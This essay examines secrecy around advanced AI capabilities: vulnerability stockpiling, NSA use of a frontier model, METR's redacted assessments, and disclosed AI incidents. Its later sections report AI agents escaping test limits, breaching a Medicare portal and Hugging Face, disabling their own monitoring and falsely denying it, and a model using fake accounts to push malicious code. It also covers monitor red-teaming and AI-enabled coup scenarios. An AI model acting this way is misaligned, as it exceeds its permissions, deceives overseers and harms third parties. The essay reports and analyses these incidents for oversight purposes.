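The security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents entered Anthropic's systems in October through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The incident shows that a company can protect its most valuable files and still have weak points elsewhere, though it doesn't show that a thief could have taken a model. Internal messages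 could reveal a secret finding even if no weights are stolen.

Both intrusions went through outside suppliers. As OpenAI warned in 2019, the risk of a leak rises with the number of partners, so *l* tends to rise too. In a hypothetical case where each partner has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, a holder with 50 partners has a 61 percent chance of avoiding a leak for a year, and one with 200 partners has a 13 percent chance. The RAND data weakly suggest the same effect. The private group had bought nine exploits from outsiders, who therefore knew about the flaws too. Seven of the nine became public, after less than a year and a half on average. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, and the group may have bought flaws that were easier to find.

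Distillation lets a rival copy a model without stealing its files. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

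A rival can distill only a model it can query, so a restricted release largely prevents distillation. Filters on public models may also slow the spread of particular skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This is plausible, because public versions of American models refuse many requests for attack code, so they provide few examples to learn from. If so, the protection was brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with June's Mythos 5 by the autumn.

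### What silence gives away

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He was right, because American physicists had agreed to withhold such papers. But the Soviet government also had evidence from spies, who had already reported on the British bomb project.

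Observers made a similar inference about AI in October 2026. Birch pointed to an article reporting that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers included nothing on cryptography. The article's sources said that large AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their unreleased models could break important encryption. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) treated the absence of cryptography papers as some evidence, but not proof, that laboratories were hiding results. Four days later, the US government announced that AI companies had reported weaknesses in current encryption.

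How much a silence proves depends on how likely it would be if there were no secret. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a laboratory is hiding something, and a laboratory with a secret would stay silent 95 percent of the time. Fission was a busy field before the war, so without a secret the journals would hardly ever have been empty. If the chance of that was 5 percent, the silence raises the suspicion to

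(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

or 83 percent. A laboratory with nothing to hide could much more easily have published 376 papers without including cryptography. If the chance of that was 50 percent, the suspicion rises only to 32 percent.

Cook gave a good reason to use the higher number. Proving a theorem that mathematicians already believe does not break any encryption, whereas an attack needs a new idea. A model could therefore do very well on famous problems without producing any results on ciphers. The suspicion turned out to be correct, but no one could have learned from the silence which algorithms were weak, or how weak.

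An organization that withholds results can make the gap in its publications harder to notice by continuing to publish harmless results in the same field. Anthropic's published papers on cryptography may have had this effect, whether or not the company intended it.

Using a secret can also expose it. Birch recounts how British code-breakers read a 1917 German telegram offering Mexico territory in the United States in return for an alliance. Britain wanted to show the telegram to the Americans without revealing that it had broken the German code, so it made the text appear to have leaked from the Mexican telegraph company. The exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that any of their exploits had become public through a customer's use, but customers seldom told the developers how they used the exploits.

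## What the holders do with it, and the concentration of power

A holder who uses a secret risks exposing it, and one who fixes the underlying weakness can no longer exploit it. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in Windows. If it tells Microsoft, the fix will protect hospitals in Ohio but also ministries in Tehran. If it keeps quiet, it may be able to read the ministries' files, but criminals who find the same flaw can attack the hospitals.

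### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies with an interest in a flaw (an "equity") decide together whether to disclose it. The government created the process in 2010 but acknowledged it only in 2014, while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

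1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work.
3. If they disagree, experts argue the case and the review board votes.
4. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year. If it learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it has one business day to decide again.

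The board can also tell only selected organisations, or limit how agencies may use the flaw. Its members include agencies that hack, such as the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, and agencies with other priorities, such as Homeland Security, Energy and State. The National Security Council has overseen the process since 2017, when the government published a revised charter. *Document* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces a statement by Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, on the four groups of interests that the board weighs:

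- Defence: how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and whether the vendor can repair it.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether agencies could get the same result another way.
- Commerce: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- International relations: how disclosure or secrecy would affect foreign partners.

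Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Joyce defended keeping some flaws for use against very capable adversaries, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). These adversaries tend to install updates promptly, so publicly known flaws are of little use against them.

The board does not review or vote on flaws that an agency bought from a seller who insists on confidentiality, or received from a foreign government under an agreement. The agency must only report them to the board's chair. The exemption for purchases is hard to justify on security grounds, because sellers often want confidentiality so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers, who then become holders too. The process also deals with flaws that agencies discover, so one that an agency planted,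 as the NSA probably did in Dual EC, might never come up for review.

The latest available figures are for fiscal 2023. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports 39 disclosed flaws. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had kept the other 10 in earlier years. The page does not give the number of flaws kept. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that vendors repaired, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

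Officials have said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, when 29 were disclosed, the board kept at most about three. But those three could be more useful to a hacker than the other 29 together, and the percentage leaves out the exempt flaws.

Only government agencies can object to a decision. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public does not know how often the hacking agencies outvote the defending ones. Compliance was also poor at first. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did so internally. The law requires the reports to Congress, but the rest of the process is only policy. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) warned that any administration could change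 it "with the stroke of a pen".

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. An attacker could use it to take over a computer across a network without the user doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

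Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and on 12 May a worm named WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The worm, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, encrypted people's files for ransom. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June a Russian attack on Ukraine, NotPetya, used the same tool and spread around the world, causing about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate.

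The government published its charter that November, under pressure over the stolen tools. The charter's defensive criteria very strongly favored disclosing the flaw, because hundreds of millions of people used Windows, an attacker could exploit the flaw without any mistake by the victim, and Microsoft could fix it. The government has not said whether the flaw went before the board. If it did, the yearly reviews after 2014 gave members several chances to disclose it.

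In the NSA's defence, a patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, and the victims had not installed it. They would have had years instead of months to install it if the agency had disclosed the flaw when it found it. Nobody outside the government can weigh that lost time against the intelligence the tool produced. The episode also exposed a weakness in reviewing flaws one at a time, because a thief who gets into the stockpile can take all of them at once, while rivals usually rediscover them separately.

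AI could change both the number of flaws and the value of keeping them secret. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) relays cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that agencies that rely on hacking tools could run short of them if companies use AI to find and repair flaws continuously. These agencies might then want to keep a larger share of the flaws they find. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the equities process must change to handle the many flaws AI will find. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle to debate thousands. The government has a new programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate fixes. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

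### The NSA's use of Mythos

When Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA had Mythos Preview, it was unclear what the agency was doing with it. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA first used it on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and later explored offensive uses.

In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting the model and advising staff on using it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran.

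The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared. TechSpot points out that it was also unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations, or whether the agency had used Mythos in any. So there is better evidence that the NSA was preparing to attack with the model than that it had done so.

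The reported justification is that America's adversaries will use such models too, which is probably true. But Anthropic had presented the restricted release as a head start for defenders. If the report is right, an agency was using that head start to prepare attacks, and the public found out only because insiders talked to a journalist.

A flaw that the NSA finds with Mythos should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, like any other flaw the government discovers. The case for keeping a Windows flaw secret may now be weaker, because Microsoft has had the same model since April and could find and repair the flaw itself.

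### The dispute over who sets the limits

The NSA was adopting the model while its parent agency, the Defense Department, was trying to remove Anthropic's products from department systems. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the company relaxed its terms for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

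| 2026 | Dispute with the Pentagon | NSA's use of Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | |
| February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, and it refuses | |
| March | Hegseth declares Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department orders its removal within 180 days | |
| April | Court cases continue | Axios reports that the agency has the model |
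| June | Court cases continue | The *Financial Times* reports offensive use and Anthropic staff inside the agency |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco finds one designation of the company unlawful | |
| September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation, two votes to one | |

The appeals court held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can need a product and still distrust its supplier. But it is hard to explain why one of the department's most secretive agencies let in Anthropic's engineers if Claude was such a danger to military systems.

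The dispute also raises the question of who should limit the use of a capability that both a company and a government hold. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, so letting a company veto lawful military work gives a few unelected people a lot of power. However, the public cannot see how intelligence agencies use such models, and a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on them. Requiring only that uses be lawful may also be a weak limit while courts have not decided how existing law applies to a new technology.

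### How exclusive access could concentrate power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. People who try to take power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse orders, as some did during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, and officials can resign or warn the public, but AI systems that replaced these people might obey.

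Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, and about secret loyalties that someone builds into systems other people then adopt. They also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Withholding a model contributes most directly to this last danger.

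*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, describes how such a monopoly might develop inside a company. A developer can use its best model to do AI research, its scarcest and most valuable kind of labour. This speeds up work on the next model, and the company may gain more by keeping that model to itself than by selling access. Apollo Research warns that the company could accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

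Either scenario can happen only if the holder needs fewer people than before, outsiders do not see what the holder can do, and no rival has equal means. The evidence for these conditions varies a lot.

There is good evidence that hacking now takes fewer people. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that an automated OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each exploit gives someone with limited access to a machine full control of it. The developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, so one person working at that pace would need about 57 years to write 948. The comparison is rough because the system and the developers worked on different flaws. Exploits can shut down a ministry's computers but can't occupy its building,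 and it is still only a forecast that AI will replace the soldiers, police and officials whom a usurper needs.

Outsiders already know little about what holders can do. They do not know how many flaws the equities board has kept secret or which encryption algorithms the AI companies found to be weak. It is much less certain that a group could hide a plan to take power, because the group might have to hide the plan from its own engineers, security staff and government contacts.

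Most of the evidence suggests that a lead over rivals doesn't last, at least for released models. Kimi K3.1 Pro took only about five months to match Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks. A researcher had already used its predecessor, Kimi K3, to find new flaws in real software, according to Aspen Digital.

Apollo's scenario requires the lead to grow. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead and progresses *s* times as fast as its nearest rival. After *t* months its lead, measured in months of the rival's progress, is

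*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*

A developer with a five-month lead keeps that lead if its rivals progress at the same speed. If it progresses twice as fast, the lead grows to 17 months after a year. All the leading developers use AI in their own research, so the lead grows only if the leader benefits more than its rivals do. A better unreleased model could give it that advantage, and outsiders would probably notice late.

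### Commercial advantage and individual insiders

Holders can also profit commercially from a withheld capability. A developer can improve its products with a model that its competitors cannot buy. A bank with early access can repair its systems sooner and use its better security to attract customers.

Secret findings can be worth money. Bitcoin's price fell in the week that the government announced weaknesses in current encryption, so anyone who knew in advance could have sold first. There is no evidence that anyone did, but outsiders would struggle to check because they do not know who received private briefings.

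Individual employees can misuse access even when their employer does not. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems. In several of these cases, they spied on partners or former partners. These people had security clearances and worked under legal restrictions. The public seldom knows what controls apply to engineers at AI companies.

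Apollo recommends that companies set rules on who may use their most advanced internal models and for what purpose. People would get more access only if they needed it, and some might need a security clearance. A dedicated team would monitor use, and an oversight board would supervise decisions to deploy a model internally. These measures would probably restrain an engineer better than a chief executive, who might choose the board's members. So Apollo also wants companies to tell government agencies what their internal models can do and what safeguards they have.

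### The case for keeping the number of holders small

Giving the capability to more people would make access less exclusive, but some of those people will be attackers. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit an unpatched flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program, and took full control of a university's server. No fixed version was available when the article appeared. The Cloud Security Alliance warned that average criminals would soon have abilities that once required a state's resources, if they did not have them already.

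Defenders would get the same models, but many would be slow to use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines this problem for "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. A criminal group can start using a new model on the day of its release, while a small hospital may need months to test and install one security fix. The argument that AI lets a few people do the work of many is therefore also an argument against wide release, because it applies to every small group that gets the model.

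Governments already hold capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, that few people want private groups to have. Citizens of democracies accept that the state controls most armed force because laws limit its use, courts can enforce those laws, and voters can replace the people in charge. On this view, it is reasonable for the NSA to have the strongest hacking models if it is subject to proper oversight.

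This is a better defence of government holders than of companies, which have no public mandate. It also depends on the overseers knowing enough to do their job, and in the equities process they may not. Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which receives classified reports on the process, and his office says that even those reports contain too little information for the committees to oversee it properly.

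Rival laboratories also limit one another. If one company abused its model, others with similar models could help its targets defend themselves, and its employees could leave for a competitor. Competition is a safeguard while the companies remain independent and roughly equal. It does much less to limit an agency that receives findings from all of them. Under the "first look" rules the NSA reportedly proposed, the agency would receive those findings and know more than any one company.

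### Does restricting access make society brittle?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose "non-proliferation", meaning policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, so containing it would require intrusive enforcement and a lot of international cooperation. They also argue that restrictions would leave fewer developers in the market. Many services would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them.

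Narayanan and Kapoor add that non-proliferation makes society brittle. People who trust the restrictions have less reason to strengthen the places where attacks would happen, such as hospital networks and software supply chains. If a model's weights leak or an adversary trains an equally capable model, society faces the danger suddenly and without preparation. They would rather build resilience, which includes helping defenders use AI, keeping the market competitive and preparing institutions to recover from attacks.

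EternalBlue supports this argument. It stayed secret for years, during which Windows users had no particular reason to protect their file sharing, and then criminals and hostile states all got it on the same day. Open models have caught up quickly at hacking, which also suggests that any barrier around a model will be temporary.

But a temporary barrier can build resilience if holders use the time to make repairs, as the Glasswing partners did. Defenders need access, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but that does not mean everyone should have it at once.

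They also expect AI to transform society slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work. That gives institutions time to adapt to most effects of AI. It is less reassuring about hacking, since attackers can adopt AI without the procurement delays a hospital faces. Resilience may take longer still in biology, where vaccines take months to arrive.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is weakest when a holder keeps flaws for its own attacks. The exclusive period then gives defenders no extra time, because the vendor does not know about the flaws. Microsoft could start work on the EternalBlue flaw only after the NSA, fearing it had lost control of the tool, reported the flaw to the company.

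## What secrecy does to error-checking and AI alignment

Microsoft could not repair a flaw that only the NSA knew about. A similar problem arises when the fault is in an AI model's behaviour and only its developer can observe it. A model is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers intend, including by respecting the limits they set. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but also from most of the people who could discover that it is not aligned.

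### Why a small circle misses errors

Outsiders can test a claim about a model's alignment only by using the model or by examining the records of its training and use. If they have only a published safety report, they can check its reasoning but not its facts.

Suppose each team of testers has a chance *m* of missing a particular fault. If *n* teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

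*m*^*n*

If *m* is 0.7, one team misses the fault 70 percent of the time, but ten independent teams all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. Teams that share tools, data and assumptions tend to miss the same faults, and if all ten worked identically, they would still all miss it 70 percent of the time. A developer therefore gains less by adding testers from its own staff than by bringing in outside testers.

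Developers also have a stake in the results. Employees who conclude that a model is unsafe may delay a product, and they may own shares in the company. They can misjudge a model's safety without being dishonest, since much of the evidence is ambiguous and people tend to prefer the interpretation that suits them. The scientists who reported botulinum "type H" had no product to sell, but their error still took about 20 months to correct, partly because so few people could check it.

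Outsiders have found faults that a developer's own staff had missed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to METR's *Updates*, the employee found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a similar result in October after two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's staff had also failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

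Withholding a model does limit the harm from such faults, because a model with 200 customers can hurt fewer people than one with millions. Using the model inside the company weakens this protection. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. Before outsiders know that a faulty model exists, it could therefore affect the company's work, including work on the next model.

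### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for alignment because faster progress leaves less time to find one model's faults before the next arrives.

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic showed them data on training, computing power and headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received a chance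 to try the unreleased models. METR therefore checked the company's records rather than the models' behaviour.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

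Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR could tell readers about the redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the missing material included indicators of progress on algorithms, analyses of what might slow development, and projections for future models.

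| METR's conclusion | What the public can examine | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | Benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models | Much of the other supporting evidence |
| AI now causes most of the speed-up | Staff comments and informal polls | Much of the reasoning behind the estimate |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | METR's statement that it found none | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

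The third conclusion matters most for the future and is the hardest for an outsider to check. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not see the full report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she had to take the report's explanation of the speed-up on trust while using it to argue that superintelligence could be much closer than most forecasters thought.

Missing data can change a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores for unreleased models, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish, make that argument hard to defend. The redacted evidence might shift opinion again, in either direction. METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several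 ways, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. More readers would be especially useful for evidence this ambiguous.

#### The August report

Brinsa recounts that METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

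The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

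This is good evidence of the problem with judges who have a stake in the result, because Anthropic left its own doubts out of the public version and outsiders learned of them only through METR. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that it let METR see both versions and publish the comparison. Testers who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be polite, but METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

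Safety assessments can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment probably lost more to redaction because of its subject. Evidence that a company has found a faster way to do AI research can also show competitors how to do the same. As AI takes over more of this research, safety evidence and trade secrets are likely to overlap more often.

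#### Parliament's request

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report and the basis for each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

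Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason applies less well to this second request, because a document that only a committee reads helps competitors only if it leaks. That risk is real. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026, stealing a key for using public models and later probing its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

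### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

METR examined Anthropic's research by agreement with the company. When an AI agent misbehaves, outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June one agent breached an Australian portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Unless officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, they lost about three months when they could have been looking for other damage and checking whether anyone else had got in the same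 way. This delay is harder to defend than Anthropic's redactions, because OpenAI could have warned the victim without telling its competitors anything.

In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the UK government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

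Hugging Face and the Australian government could examine their own systems, but misconduct inside a developer's systems may leave no evidence anywhere else. On 20 October OpenAI described two such cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Other researchers might find one, but they would need the agents' records and probably the models. METR warned in the same month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so even the developer's records may be incomplete.

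OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing 19 embarrassing cases that it could have kept quiet, since a company that published nothing would look safer even if it weren't. But outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from these cases, because they don't know how many tasks the agents performed or how many incidents OpenAI missed or left out.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute has its own staff and can run its own tests on models that the public cannot use. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using several models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the models could do, it gave them internet access and had some of their safety filters turned off.

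On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. The institute's *Incident Report* disclosed this a week later, on 4 August.

Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

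Few outsiders could have discovered this, because only selected partners had access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart had filters. An outside tester with unusual access found a serious fault and told the public about it much sooner than Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

The same access helped create the danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the institute acknowledged that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. A few specialists had this much trouble containing an unfiltered model, so giving the same version to everyone would have been much riskier. The incident therefore supports outside testing under strict controls, but not general release.

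#### Working out why it happened

The institute and Anthropic each investigated the incident and published their findings on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation too, but its justifications were invalid.

The experiments count against the explanation that the model was confused and would have behaved well if it had known that the people were real. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning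 describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming test result by pointing to such reasoning.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training might have made the models less willing to attack, or they might have recognised that they were being tested, in which case they could be no safer in ordinary use. Readers know the question is open because two organisations had the models and published separate analyses. If only one had investigated, readers might have received a single explanation with no sign that anyone disputed it.

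The institute's access depends on the developers' consent. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. In December a UK minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the institute tests many leading models but not all.

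### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will hide it for months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. AGI here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task.

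During those months, perhaps only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies were too burdensome. Most of the world's alignment researchers would be unable to help because they would not know what was happening. Kokotajlo thinks this arrangement is likely to end in catastrophe. He also considers it unethical because a few people would impose the risk on everyone else and could gain enormous power if they succeeded.

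Kokotajlo no longer accepts the objection that an announcement would make competitors race harder, because he expects them to race as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out, much as Soviet spies learned of the American atomic bomb project while the American public knew nothing. If he is right, secrecy would keep the information from people who could help with safety but not from the main rival.

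Events in 2026 fit parts of this forecast. Anthropic uses unreleased models in research that is accelerating, and the public cannot see most of the best evidence about it. But Anthropic let METR in and allowed it to publish its main conclusions, so the secrecy was less complete than Kokotajlo feared.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", reached a less definite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered separately the effects of openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

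Openness about science and code lets more groups build advanced AI, so one group is less likely to monopolise it. It can also let outside researchers work on safety with up-to-date methods. However, it narrows the gap between competitors, and a developer with only a small lead may lose the race if it pauses to make its system safer.

Suppose the leading developer needs four months for safety work that does not make its model more capable. With a six-month lead, it can finish the work and still be two months ahead. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to two months, a rival that skips the work will overtake it. The leader then has to choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead, and the less careful developer may be the first to build the most powerful system.

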